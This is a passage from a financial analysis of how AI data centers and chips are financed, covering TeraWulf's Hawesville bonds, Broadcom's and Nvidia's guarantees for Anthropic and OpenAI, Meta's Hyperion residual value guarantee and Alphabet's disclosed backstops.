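According to The News International's *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (2026), which cited the Financial Times, TeraWulf was preparing in early December 2026 to sell about $5 billion of high-yield bonds for the campus within days. Morgan Stanley would lead the sale, and TeraWulf would add about $1 billion of its own money. Debt would cover 83% of the total, more than at Abernathy but less than at Meridian Arc. TeraWulf could cover most or all of its contribution with the remaining proceeds of its April share sale and the roughly $530 million it had agreed to accept for its Abernathy stake.

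#### Why the amount grew

In July, TeraWulf had planned to borrow about $3.5 billion through high-yield bonds and its first leveraged loan, a loan to a company with a low credit rating or a lot of debt. Interest on such loans usually moves with market rates. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, had agreed in May to pay 4.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate for one, according to 智通财经. The December reports mention only bonds.

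The planned debt had therefore grown by 43% in five months. TeraWulf does not seem to be relying much more heavily on debt than before, because the earlier $3.5 billion would already have covered 78% to 88% of the $4 billion to $4.5 billion that Moadel reported it expected to spend on development. The larger change is in the total, since TeraWulf now wants to raise $6 billion, at least $1.5 billion more than its development estimate.

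Interest explains part of the difference. If TeraWulf borrows $5 billion at 7% and waits 18 months for the full rent, it will owe about $525 million in interest before the campus is fully open. The rest might pay for reserves, fees and a contingency for cost overruns. The bonds will also pay for the buildings' power infrastructure, and the July figure may have covered only the first phases.

#### What Fluor's contract adds

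TeraWulf announced a construction contract with Fluor on the same day as Google's support. Fluor will handle engineering, purchasing and construction for all three buildings, so TeraWulf can hold one company responsible instead of dozens. Early work has begun on the $4 billion campus, according to *Fluor wins EPC contract on $4B Kentucky data center campus* (Obando, 2026).

Until the end of 2027, this contract matters more to bondholders than Google's guarantee. How much the contract protects them depends on who pays for overruns and delays. A 10% overrun on $4 billion would cost $400 million, or 40% of the equity TeraWulf plans to put in. If the finished campus opened a month late, TeraWulf would miss about $79 million of rent and owe another $29 million of interest.

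#### Ratings and price

As of December 4, the bonds had no rating and no interest rate. TeraWulf's finance chief, Patrick Fleury, said it was too early to comment on pricing but that investors' first reactions had been positive, Faisal reported. He noted that the company's first project bond, sold at 7.75%, now yielded about 7%. At 7%, interest on the new bonds would be $350 million a year, and each additional percentage point would add $50 million.

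The rent should comfortably cover the interest if Anthropic pays. If the rent rises 3% a year, as it does at River Bend, it would start at about $707 million and reach $1.24 billion in the last year. If 85% is left after operating costs, as TeraWulf expects at Lake Mariner, the project would have $601 million in its first full year, or 1.7 times the interest. If TeraWulf also repaid the principal in equal annual payments over 20 years, the ratio would be about 1.27.

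TeraWulf is marketing the bonds as high yield, probably for the same reasons as at Lake Mariner: Google's support starts late and may be capped. The end condition should hurt the rating less, because Google's support ends only after Anthropic has become a strong borrower itself.

Google's release could still make refinancing harder when the bonds fall due. If TeraWulf sells five-year bonds, as it did for Lake Mariner, it will have to refinance most of the $5 billion around the end of 2031. At Lake Mariner, Google should still be guaranteeing the rent when TeraWulf refinances in 2030. At Hawesville, if the rating releases Google in 2028, the new lenders will have had only Anthropic's promise to rely on for about three years by then. They may accept that, since Anthropic would presumably be much larger. But whether they lend, and at what interest rate, will depend on Anthropic's prospects in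 2031 and not on the earlier rating.

TeraWulf could do little to help bondholders if Anthropic failed. 智通财经 reports that Anthropic has also agreed to use AI computing capacity at two other TeraWulf data centers, so TeraWulf could lose its most important customer at several sites at once. The planned bond sale is also nearly as large as TeraWulf's stock-market value, which was about $5.8 billion on November 4.

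#### How the shares reacted

TeraWulf's shares rose about 15% before the market opened on July 6, when it announced the Anthropic lease and the sale of its Abernathy stake. They fell 6.6% on November 4, the day it disclosed Google's support. The whole sector fell that day, partly because the Texas governor-elect had promised a moratorium on data centers. By early afternoon, when TeraWulf was down 4%, Cipher had fallen 18% and another former miner, IREN, 9%, according to Moadel. Both have large projects in Texas, so their steeper falls are not good evidence that Google's guarantee protected TeraWulf. After the report of the $5 billion bond sale in December, TeraWulf's shares fell about 4% in overnight trading.

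## Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's chips

Anthropic gets its chips through separate companies, and the $5 billion that TeraWulf wants to borrow for Hawesville would not pay for them. The chips cost far more than the buildings. Epoch AI counted about $15.2 billion of debt on the five data centers that Fluidstack is leasing for Anthropic, and $34.5 billion on the first large batch of TPUs for such sites. Broadcom, which has developed TPUs with Google since 2016, guarantees most of the chip debt.

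### A company that owns only chips

The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that none of the three companies wanted to own the chips. Anthropic had no credit rating and could not borrow enough to buy them itself, Google was already spending record sums, and Broadcom did not want to tie up its capital.

On June 8, 2026, Broadcom arranged for the investment firm Apollo to take over the contracts to buy the racks and lease them out, according to Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Investors led by Apollo committed $34.5 billion in debt financing to a special-purpose vehicle, which buys more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years.

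Atlas SP Partners, Apollo's structured-finance unit, owns the SPV and supplied its $800 million of equity, according to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, which draws on Bloomberg's coverage. Debt makes up almost 98% of the SPV's funding, compared with 92% at Meridian Arc, the most indebted of the building projects.

The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt and the collateral grow together, unlike at Abernathy. Epoch AI expects the lenders to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

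Construction delays can still affect the chip lenders, because each lease starts only when the data center is ready, according to a person familiar with the deal cited by 张 in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？*. A rack waiting for a late building earns nothing while it loses value. If racks lose their value evenly over five years, $1 billion of them loses about $17 million a month.

### Three groups of lenders

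The SPV divided its debt into three tranches, or groups of notes with different claims on the same payments and racks.

| | A1 | A2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $6 billion | $24 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Interest rate | 1 percentage point above Treasury yields | 5.75% | 8.5% |
| Broadcom's support | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claim on the racks | Senior | Senior | Junior |

Banks bought the A1 notes, while insurers and other institutions, including Apollo's Athene, bought the A2 notes. 董 reports that both senior tranches got private ratings in the middle of investment grade.

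That rating is well below Google's own AA+, yet the A2 notes pay two percentage points less than the 7.75% on TeraWulf's Google-backed Lake Mariner bonds. The guarantor's support for the A2 notes grows as the racks are installed, and the A2 investors are not financing an unfinished building.

The notes repay all their principal over five years, according to 张. If the SPV drew the full amount at once, paid 5.75% on both senior tranches and made equal annual payments, it would need about $8.2 billion a year from Anthropic. That is almost nine times the average rent at Hawesville and about 12% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

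### What happens if Anthropic stops paying

Once Anthropic has missed payments for a set period, Broadcom can either take over the lease or have the racks sold.

If Broadcom takes over the lease on the same terms, the payments continue and investors in all three tranches should be paid. Broadcom would then have about a million TPUs to use or lease to someone else. Google would be the obvious customer, since its own services run on TPUs.

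In a sale, the money goes first to the A1 and A2 lenders. If it does not cover what they are owed, Broadcom pays the rest. The B lenders get only what is left after the A1 and A2 lenders have been repaid in full, and Atlas is paid last.

Broadcom puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion, slightly less than the $30 billion of senior debt, probably because Anthropic will have started paying for the first racks before the last ones arrive. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic* describes the backstop as covering interest payments. But five years of interest on the senior notes would total only about $5.4 billion, so a $29 billion maximum makes sense only if the backstop also covers principal.

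Suppose Anthropic defaults two years into the lease. On the assumptions above, the SPV still owes $19.0 billion to the senior lenders and $2.9 billion to the junior ones. The racks cost about $35 billion, and what they now bring depends on how fast they have lost value:

| How the racks lose value | Sale price | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over six years | $23.3 billion | Nothing | All $2.9 billion |
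| Evenly over five years | $21.0 billion | Nothing | $2.0 billion |
| Evenly over four years | $17.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Nothing |
| Evenly over three years | $11.7 billion | $7.3 billion | Nothing |
| To 10% of cost in a slump | $3.5 billion | $15.5 billion | Nothing |

The senior lenders lose nothing in any of these cases, as long as Broadcom can pay. The junior lenders can lose everything if the chips last four years instead of six, even though that is within normal aging for the racks.

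The junior lenders would much prefer that Broadcom take over the lease, but Broadcom has no duty to protect them. In the four-year case, a sale would cost Broadcom $1.5 billion, while a takeover would commit it to paying about $24.6 billion over the remaining three years. Broadcom would choose the takeover only if it had a good use for the racks or another customer for them.

### What the interest-rate gap reveals

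Unlike Google's building deals, the chip deal allows a direct comparison between debt with a guarantee and debt without one. The A2 and B notes depend on the same tenant and racks, but the B notes pay 2.75 percentage points more.

On $30 billion of debt, the 2.75-point gap comes to $825 million in the first year. The annual amount falls as the debt shrinks, for a total of about $2.6 billion over five years. Broadcom's guarantee would save that much if it explained the whole gap.

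Epoch AI points out that the guarantee doesn't explain the whole 2.75-point gap between the two rates, because the A2 lenders also get paid before the B lenders. In the five-year row of the table, the A2 lenders recover everything without any help from Broadcom, while the B lenders lose almost a third of what they are owed. Senior lenders would therefore have accepted less than 8.5% even with no guarantor. If they had asked for 7%, for example, the guarantee would be worth 1.25 points, or about $1.2 billion over the five years, and the other 1.5 points would be the extra interest the B lenders get for being repaid second.

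So 2.75 points is an upper bound, although the figure is a little uncertain. 董 reports that the B notes sold at face value, but 张 reports that they sold at 98 to 99 cents on the dollar. That discount would raise the buyers' return by roughly 0.4 to 0.8 points and push the gap above three points.

The bound also applies only to the price of the debt, and the guarantee may have had more effect on the amount raised. The $4.5 billion of junior notes went to the investors most willing to bet on Anthropic. Raising nearly eight times as much on those terms might have required a much higher rate or been impossible. Some bidders had to decide without seeing Anthropic's financial data, according to Financial Times reporting that 张 cites, and others dropped out because they disliked lending in stages.

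A rougher comparison gives a similar number. The Decoder reports that data-center projects with Google's backing borrow at a median rate of 7.1%, compared with 9.3% for neoclouds that rely on Nvidia chips. The two groups include different companies and sites, so the gap of 2.2 percentage points could reflect many things besides Google's support.

Google's fee at Lake Mariner is about 1.6% a year of its maximum payment. Savings of $2.6 billion on Broadcom's $29 billion guarantee would be 1.8% a year, and the true value is probably well below that. Google's fee looks high by comparison, but Google had reason to charge more because it was guaranteeing the rent of Fluidstack, an unrated startup, for twice as long as Broadcom's guarantee.

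### Racks and buildings as collateral

A building with a good power connection holds its value much longer than chips, which can lose value sharply whenever a new generation comes out (황, 2026, *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원*). According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, chips also have no deep resale market yet, and custom chips suit only particular kinds of work. A buyer of used TPUs needs software that runs on them, which rules out many companies that could use Nvidia's chips.

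One big advantage of chips over a building is that the owner can move them. A lender who seizes racks in rural Indiana can sell them to someone in Oregon.

Moving the chips would be complicated, though, because Google sells TPUs in "pods" that connect thousands of chips into one system. The buyer would have to take the system apart and reassemble it somewhere with enough power and cooling. A buyer might well prefer to leave the racks where they are, and would then need a deal with whoever controlled the building, which could be Google if Anthropic had collapsed.

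Chip lenders deal with the faster loss of value mostly by getting repaid sooner. On the assumptions above, the SPV repays 37% of its senior debt in the first two years. River Bend would repay about 9% of its debt in the same time if it paid in equal installments over 15 years. The SPV will also have no debt left to refinance, unlike most of the building projects.

### A second deal, almost twice as large

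Broadcom intended the June financing to be the first of many in a program to supply more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028 for customers including Anthropic and OpenAI (Broadcom, 2026). At the June price, that capacity would cost about $700 billion, and backing the same share of it would expose Broadcom to almost $600 billion.

Broadcom had $19.6 billion in cash and $66.7 billion of debt in early May, and its operations generated $10.5 billion of cash that quarter. It could cover a $29 billion loss with about nine months of operating cash flow if business stayed good, but Anthropic could easily default while Broadcom's other AI customers were also cutting orders. As recently as March, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was wary of using the company's balance sheet this way, 张 reports. S&P judged the June guarantee mildly negative for Broadcom's credit.

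In October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a $63 billion financing for another SPV, which will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom promised "residual value support" equal to the senior part of the financing. Reuters' sources put that part at about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total (KSL, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*). The conditions under which Broadcom would have to pay are not public.

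The share of the debt that Broadcom backs has fallen from 87% in June, and the part without its support has grown from $4.5 billion to about $19.5 billion. Lenders were apparently willing to take much more of the risk on Anthropic, although it is impossible to know how much they charged for it without the interest rates.

In dollars, Broadcom's promises still more than doubled. The two maximums add up to $72.5 billion, or about seven quarters of operating cash flow at the spring's rate. Broadcom's actual peak exposure should be somewhat lower, because Anthropic will be paying down the first set of racks while the second set arrives. Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that several such deals in a short time would raise its risk.

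Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged in its IPO filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest. If Anthropic used the loan to pay for racks covered by Broadcom's guarantee, each payment would reduce what Broadcom could owe the SPV's lenders and increase what Anthropic owed Broadcom.

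## Guarantees by Meta and Nvidia

Meta needed tens of billions of dollars for Hyperion, a data-center campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, but wanted to be able to leave after a few years, so it guaranteed part of the campus's future value. Nvidia's largest guarantee is more like Google's, because it covers payments another company owes for buildings full of Nvidia's chips.

### Hyperion: the tenant guarantees its own building

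Meta announced in October 2025 that it would develop Hyperion through a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta estimated that the buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment would cost about $27 billion, excluding the chips.

Meta also rents the whole campus from the venture. The leases begin in 2029 and commit Meta to about $12.3 billion, according to *Moody's flags $662 billion risk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The rent averages about $3.1 billion a year over the four-year first term, after which Meta can renew or leave.

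Investors would not fund a $27 billion campus backed only by $12.3 billion in rent, so Meta added a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation and the campus is worth less than an agreed sum, Meta pays the difference, up to $28 billion, which is slightly more than the construction cost.

#### What Meta would owe if it left

Suppose Meta leaves when the first term ends in 2033, and the guaranteed sum is $28 billion. Its bill depends on what the campus is then worth:

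| Value of the campus | Meta pays |
|---|---|
| $30 billion | Nothing |
| $24 billion | $4 billion |
| $18 billion | $10 billion |
| $8 billion | $20 billion |

In the $18 billion case, Meta would have spent $22.3 billion, including rent, for four years of use. That is about $5.6 billion a year, 80% more than the rent alone.

Meta might do better to renew its lease. Another four years at the same rent would cost $12.3 billion, only $2.3 billion more than leaving, and Meta would keep the use of the campus. But renewing could merely postpone the payment, and Meta would face a larger bill in 2037 if the campus lost value faster than the guaranteed sum fell.

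Meta's maximum loss is higher than $28 billion because it could also lose the value of its 20% stake. It has reportedly arranged a second venture, worth about $13 billion, for a campus in El Paso, Texas. If Meta guaranteed the same share of the cost there as at Hyperion, its two guarantees would total about $41 billion.

#### Why lenders get a different kind of protection

Google has to pay if Anthropic or Fluidstack defaults, whether or not Google has a use for the building, whereas Meta has to pay if it decides to leave, and it can compare the cost of leaving with the cost of another term.

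Hyperion's lenders have a much stronger tenant than Fluidstack, but they rely on Meta alone. Meta owes both the rent and the guarantee, so if it collapsed, they would lose both. The guarantee protects investors if Meta is financially healthy but no longer wants the campus. At Hawesville, by contrast, once the guarantee is in force, the rent would stop only if Anthropic and Google both failed.

### How these promises stay off the balance sheet

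Under U.S. accounting rules, a company generally records a lease on its balance sheet when the landlord hands over the building, so Meta has not yet recorded the Hyperion leases.

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to $969 billion of future lease payments, according to a Moody's analysis reported by Lichtenberg. About $662 billion of that was for leases that had not begun, equal to 113% of the five companies' adjusted debt. By March 2026, commitments to future leases had passed $700 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026).

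David Gonzales, one of the two Moody's analysts behind the report, told Fortune that the companies had not yet received the buildings and would record the leases when they did, so they had not avoided a liability.

Renewals and guarantees can stay off the balance sheet for longer. A company counts the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a chance above 70%. It records a payment under a residual value guarantee only if it will probably leave and have to pay. Between those two tests is a gap:

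| Chance that the tenant renews | Rent for the renewal period | Payment under the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Recorded | Not recorded |
| 60% | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| 10% | Not recorded | Recorded, if the building has lost value |

In the middle row, if the campus is worth $18 billion, Meta would either renew and pay another $12.3 billion in rent or leave and pay $10 billion. It would have to pay at least $10 billion either way, but it would record neither amount. Moody's describes this case, in which a company thinks it is likely to renew but is not reasonably certain.

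Meta has recorded no liability for the $28 billion because it judged a payment under its guarantee to be "not probable". That judgment may well be right, since nobody knows in 2026 what an AI campus will be worth in 2033, but the same uncertainty makes the guarantee risky.

Short leases make the problem more common because tenants can leave sooner. Hyperscalers now often sign for five years instead of 10 to 15, according to GlobeSt's *AI giants could be downplaying $662B in future lease risks* (2026).

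Moody's warned that the recorded liability is "unlikely to reflect certain plausible future scenarios". It may add some of the expected payments to its own measure of the companies' debt, which would affect its view of their credit regardless of what the accounts show. Investors can find the $28 billion in Meta's filings, but they are less likely to find it by comparing companies' reported debt.

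### Nvidia's support for neoclouds

Nvidia makes most of its money selling AI chips, and a neocloud can't use them without what Nvidia calls "land, power, and shell". The shell is the building without its computers.

By January 2026, Nvidia had guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of data-center rent for a few AI cloud companies, as Nvidia (2026) disclosed in its report for the quarter to July. Nvidia has to pay if a company defaults on its lease. The maximum falls as the companies pay their rent over five to seven years. The companies have also put $712 million in escrow to cover possible defaults, which reduces Nvidia's net exposure to about $2.8 billion.

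If a tenant defaults, Nvidia can take over the lease and use the space or sublet it. Google has the same option at Lake Mariner, but would find it easier to fill the building because it runs a large cloud business.

#### Buying what the neoclouds cannot sell

Nvidia also makes promises that can cost it money even if nobody defaults. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed an order, initially valued at $6.3 billion, under which Nvidia agreed to buy any computing capacity CoreWeave could not sell to other customers through April 2032.

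In the quarter ending in July 2026, Nvidia introduced a similar arrangement for several AI cloud companies. The companies buy Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia commits to rent computing power from them, usually for six years. A company can take the capacity back at any time and sell it to someone who pays more.

For example, Nvidia might commit to $1 billion of capacity a year from one neocloud. If the neocloud sells 70% of it to others, Nvidia pays for the remaining $300 million. If demand collapses, Nvidia pays the whole $1 billion. Nvidia can use the capacity it pays for in its own research, but it gets the most capacity when the market price of computing power is low.

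Unlike a rent guarantee, a promise to buy unsold capacity gives the tenant income that may keep it from failing. It could also require Nvidia to pay in a milder slump, when several neoclouds have idle machines but none goes bankrupt.

#### How the total reached $164.5 billion

Nvidia has also signed leases of about 15 years that it expects to pass on to other companies. Until it does, Nvidia is the tenant and would owe the rent once the buildings open. The table lists its commitments as of the end of July 2026 and guarantees it signed in August for an OpenAI campus in Ohio.

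| Promise | Maximum | When Nvidia has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees of AI clouds' rent | $3.5 billion | The tenant defaults |
| Guarantees for the Ohio campus | $105 billion | The tenant, an OpenAI affiliate, defaults in certain ways |
| Commitments to AI clouds | $36 billion | The cloud company does not sell the capacity to others |
| Leases meant for other companies | $20 billion | The lease has begun and nobody has taken it over |
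| Total | $164.5 billion | |

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, The Information arrived at the same total, added more than $7 billion of investments in AI clouds, and reported that Nvidia had over $170 billion "on the line". Guarantees make up only $108.5 billion of that.

By October 25, the guarantees had grown to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio campus still accounted for up to $105 billion, so the others had grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in one quarter. Nvidia had paid nothing under any of the guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

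Neoclouds remain risky borrowers despite this support. CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than 15% in October, Parekh reports, about twice what TeraWulf's Google-backed bonds yielded in early December. Nvidia's promises cover particular leases and blocks of capacity, while holders of CoreWeave's corporate bonds depend on the whole company for repayment.

### OpenAI's campus in Ohio

The Ohio guarantee is more than twice the size of all Google's backstops combined. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is building the campus in Pike County, partly on federal land once used to enrich uranium. An OpenAI affiliate will lease about 4.25 gigawatts of critical IT load there for 20 years.

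The terms Nvidia describes closely resemble those TeraWulf has disclosed for Hawesville. Each guarantee generally starts when its lease begins, covers defined parts of the rent and power payments, and ends early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating.

SB Energy will build the campus in nine phases. Nvidia expects the first to open in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in late January 2028. If the phases are equal, each adds about $11.7 billion to Nvidia's maximum liability. If OpenAI defaulted with only two phases open, Nvidia would therefore owe at most about $23 billion.

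Nvidia may never owe the full $105 billion at once, because its exposure to the first buildings will be falling by the time the last ones open. The maximum is about $25 million per megawatt, three times the figure at Abernathy and slightly less than at River Bend, where Google backs the whole lease.

#### Is it a guarantee of the rent or of the building?

The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* describes the deal as a residual value guarantee, under which Nvidia would pay only what the owner could not recover by selling the buildings or finding another tenant.

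According to Nvidia's filing, certain defaults by the tenant trigger the guarantee, which covers only parts of the lease and power payments. It is much closer to Google's promise at Hubbard than to Meta's at Hyperion. If OpenAI paid its rent for 20 years and then left, Nvidia would owe nothing, no matter how little the buildings were worth.

Both descriptions could be partly right. A default could trigger the guarantee, and the contract could then subtract whatever a new tenant pays from what Nvidia owes. If so, a default would cost Nvidia little in a strong market and a great deal in a weak one.

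#### From $250 billion to $105 billion

In July 2026, The Next Web reported that Nvidia was in talks to backstop about $250 billion of OpenAI's financing. The resulting deal for the Ohio campus, which the two companies announced on August 17, had a maximum of $105 billion, $145 billion less than the earlier figure (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*).

Nvidia may have postponed part of the risk instead of rejecting it. It has an option to support about 3.8 gigawatts more at the same site. At the same rate per megawatt, that would add $94 billion and bring the total to about $199 billion.

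The option is worth a lot to Nvidia because it can see how OpenAI and the first buildings perform before guaranteeing more. A single $250 billion guarantee would have committed it from the start. OpenAI and SB Energy may find the second half of the campus harder to finance because no one has promised to guarantee it.

### What Nvidia gets in return

In exchange for the guarantees, the Ohio campus will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. Equipping the first half of the campus could bring Nvidia more than $100 billion in processor sales, according to Techstrong.it. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so $100 billion of sales would produce roughly $75 billion of gross profit.

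The guarantee looks cheap compared with that profit. Even if a default cost Nvidia the full $105 billion, the company would still expect to profit unless the chance of default were above 71%.

But that sum assumes Nvidia would otherwise have sold none of the chips. In its July report, Nvidia said it could not get enough supplies for some products, so it could presumably have sold many of the chips elsewhere. If only a fifth of the sales depended on the guarantee, the extra gross profit would be $15 billion, and a 14% chance of a full loss would offset it.

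Nvidia argues that a lack of buildings and power limits how much computing its customers can install. The Next Web reported that Raj Mirpuri, who runs Nvidia's AI cloud business, said powered data centers were very hard to find. If he is right, guaranteeing a new campus creates sales that Nvidia would not otherwise have made. The exclusive arrangement may also cover several generations of chips, since the leases run for 20 years.

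Google has much the same motive, since the buildings it backs for TPUs won't be filled with Nvidia's chips. But Google has also received rewards such as warrants and fees, while Nvidia's main reward in Ohio is the exclusive right to supply the site. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, so it would share in the developer's profits.

#### The worry about artificial demand

The deal for OpenAI's Ohio data center revived fears of a "circular" AI bubble, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI and SB Energy, guarantees OpenAI's payments to SB Energy, and sells the chips for the data center. It can book the chip sales within a few years, but it could incur losses on the guarantee at any time over the next two decades.

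The guarantee does not pay for any chips. OpenAI or its financiers still have to find that money, and OpenAI has to earn enough from its customers to keep paying the rent. If it does, Nvidia will only have helped to meet real demand sooner, but if it doesn't, Nvidia will have made some of its sales by taking on a risk that lenders did not want.

#### Whether Nvidia could pay

Nvidia could afford a very large loss at its current earnings. Its operations generated $74.4 billion of cash in the six months to July 2026, and at that rate it could cover its maximum of $118 billion in a little under ten months. Broadcom would need about 21 months to cover its own maximum.

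Nvidia would probably have to pay on its guarantees in much worse conditions than Google would. Data centers brought in 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter, while Google can also draw on its search advertising. An AI slump deep enough to bring down OpenAI would also cut Nvidia's chip sales. Nvidia would still have to pay its suppliers. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, and it can cancel or reschedule only some of those orders.

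Nvidia may soon take on more risk. In August, it signed preliminary agreements with several large investors for financing platforms that could raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The investors would decide which projects to fund, and Nvidia could choose to guarantee part of the residual value of some. If it backed a tenth of $500 billion, its guarantees would grow by $50 billion.

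### Adding up Big Tech's guarantees

The largest known guarantees come to about $267 billion:

| Guarantor | Maximum | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $118 billion | Rent and power payments by OpenAI and neoclouds |
| Broadcom | $72.5 billion | Debt on the chips that Anthropic leases |
| Alphabet | $48.0 billion | Rent, and some power payments, by Fluidstack and Anthropic |
| Meta | $28 billion | The value of a campus that Meta uses itself |

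The sum above is close to the figure of up to $300 billion sometimes given for Big Tech's guarantees. That figure almost certainly includes the chipmakers, because Alphabet and Meta account for only $76 billion of the sum. A guarantee for El Paso would bring the sum closer to $280 billion.

The total combines maximum exposures, so it is a poor forecast of losses. Most of the guarantees are not yet in force, and the four companies will reach their highest exposure in different years.

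*Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* (Yamada, 2026) reports a much larger estimate, made by the newspaper Nikkei, for Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. It is not comparable with the $267 billion because it includes leases and contracts to buy chips, which the companies expect to pay in full, whereas a guarantor hopes to pay nothing. It also leaves out Nvidia and Broadcom, which together account for more than two-thirds of the smaller figure.

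Leases and purchase contracts can help suppliers and developers borrow before a hyperscaler has paid anything, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). Microsoft's $17 billion contract with the neocloud Nebius, which Khaleej Times describes, could help Nebius borrow without Microsoft guaranteeing any debt.

Broadcom's guarantees and nearly all of Alphabet's depend directly or indirectly on Anthropic, and $105 billion of Nvidia's depends on OpenAI. As much as $225 billion of the $267 billion, or about 85%, therefore depends on these two AI companies.

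## What Alphabet's accounts show

In the notes to its quarterly accounts, Alphabet reports a single total of $48.0 billion for all its data-center backstops and does not name the developers or tenants. Outsiders can only compare that total with the deals that other companies have announced.

### From $6.5 billion to $48.0 billion

Alphabet had no such backstops at the end of 2024. They first appeared in its *Form 10-Q* for September 2025. The December and June figures below come from Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* for June 2026, and the latest comes from Sean's account of the October filing. All are notional amounts, the most Google could have to pay in the default scenarios its contracts specify.

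| End of | Signed backstops | Increase since the previous date | Known deals in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $6.5 billion | $6.5 billion | Lake Mariner, Barber Lake |
| December 2025 | $16.9 billion | $10.4 billion | Abernathy, River Bend |
| June 2026 | $43.8 billion | $26.8 billion | Meridian Arc, possibly Hubbard |
| September 2026 | $48.0 billion | $4.2 billion | Possibly Hubbard |

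Alphabet's first total, a maximum of $6.5 billion, probably counts the termination fees Google would pay to leave the leases. It evidently does not count the full rent at Lake Mariner and Barber Lake, because Fluidstack's rent there came to $9.7 billion, and Google might owe much of that if it took over the leases. The two announced backstops add up to only $4.6 billion, so the remaining $1.9 billion or so comes from some other deal or from a difference in measurement.

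River Bend, where Google backs the whole lease and other costs, accounts for about $9 billion of the next increase, and Abernathy accounts for $1.3 billion. Together they come to $10.3 billion, almost exactly the amount Alphabet added. River Bend alone therefore made up more than half of Alphabet's total at the end of 2025.

Most of the $26.8 billion that Alphabet added in the first half of 2026 is harder to trace, because the amounts at Meridian Arc and Hubbard are not public. 张 reports that The Information's sources said in August that Google was backing about ten projects with 2.4 gigawatts of capacity. Lake Mariner, Abernathy, Barber Lake and River Bend account for about 980 megawatts and $15.2 billion. That would leave about 1,420 megawatts and $28.6 billion of guarantees for the other projects, or $20 million per megawatt.

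That is more than twice the $8 million to $9 million per megawatt at the three sites where Google's backstop roughly matches the project debt, and well above Meridian Arc's budget of $14.4 million per megawatt. The newer guarantees therefore probably cover more than the cost of the buildings, such as a larger part of the rent or the power bill. Alphabet's description of the backstops also broadened, from relating to data-center leases in 2025 to payment obligations relating to data centers by June 2026. The longest remaining term had grown from 10 years to 15.

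### Promised but not yet signed

Alphabet has also promised backstops that it has not yet signed. In June 2026 it had agreed to provide an estimated $24.1 billion of them for data centers and energy supply, but still had to settle terms with the data-center providers. By September the promised amount was $27.7 billion, which brought the total of signed and promised backstops to $75.7 billion.

About $10.0 billion of the September amount is for Crux AI, a computing venture with Blackstone in which Google has a minority stake. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's backlog of future revenue includes a $16.8 billion contract with the venture. Google would thus be helping a customer it partly owns get the buildings it needs.

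#### Whether Hawesville was among them

Google's support for Anthropic's Hawesville leases became public on November 4, so it is not in the $48.0 billion of signed backstops, but it could well have been part of the $27.7 billion.

The description is consistent with a guarantee for TeraWulf. Alphabet had made one agreement but still had to settle terms with the providers, which suggests that the agreement was with someone else. This may have been Anthropic, which was discussing lease guarantees with Google in June. TeraWulf plans to borrow about $5 billion, and a guarantee of that size would fit within the $17.7 billion that was not for Crux AI.

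But the description fits Hubbard at least as well, since that project combines a data center with its own power plant. It is unclear from Alphabet's filings which project the description refers to.

Alphabet's next annual report may help show whether Hawesville was among the promises. If it was, signing the deal moved perhaps $5 billion from one category to the other and left the combined $75.7 billion unchanged. If it was not, the combined amount should have risen. But other deals signed in the same quarter could easily hide the difference.

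### Guarantees for power equipment

Alphabet reports a separate set of guarantees for companies that plan to supply it with electricity. These companies have to order equipment years before they need it, and Google promises to pay the suppliers if the companies do not. For example, if a power developer ordered $500 million of turbines for a plant that would supply Google and then ran out of money, Google would have to cover what the developer owed, up to the limit of the guarantee, and might get the turbines.

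*Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in Alphabet's annual report, lists a maximum of $5.7 billion under the company's guarantees at the end of 2025. The maximum rose to $7.6 billion in June 2026 and tripled to $22.8 billion in September. The guarantees Alphabet had in June ended no later than September, so most of the new total must come from guarantees it signed or extended since June.

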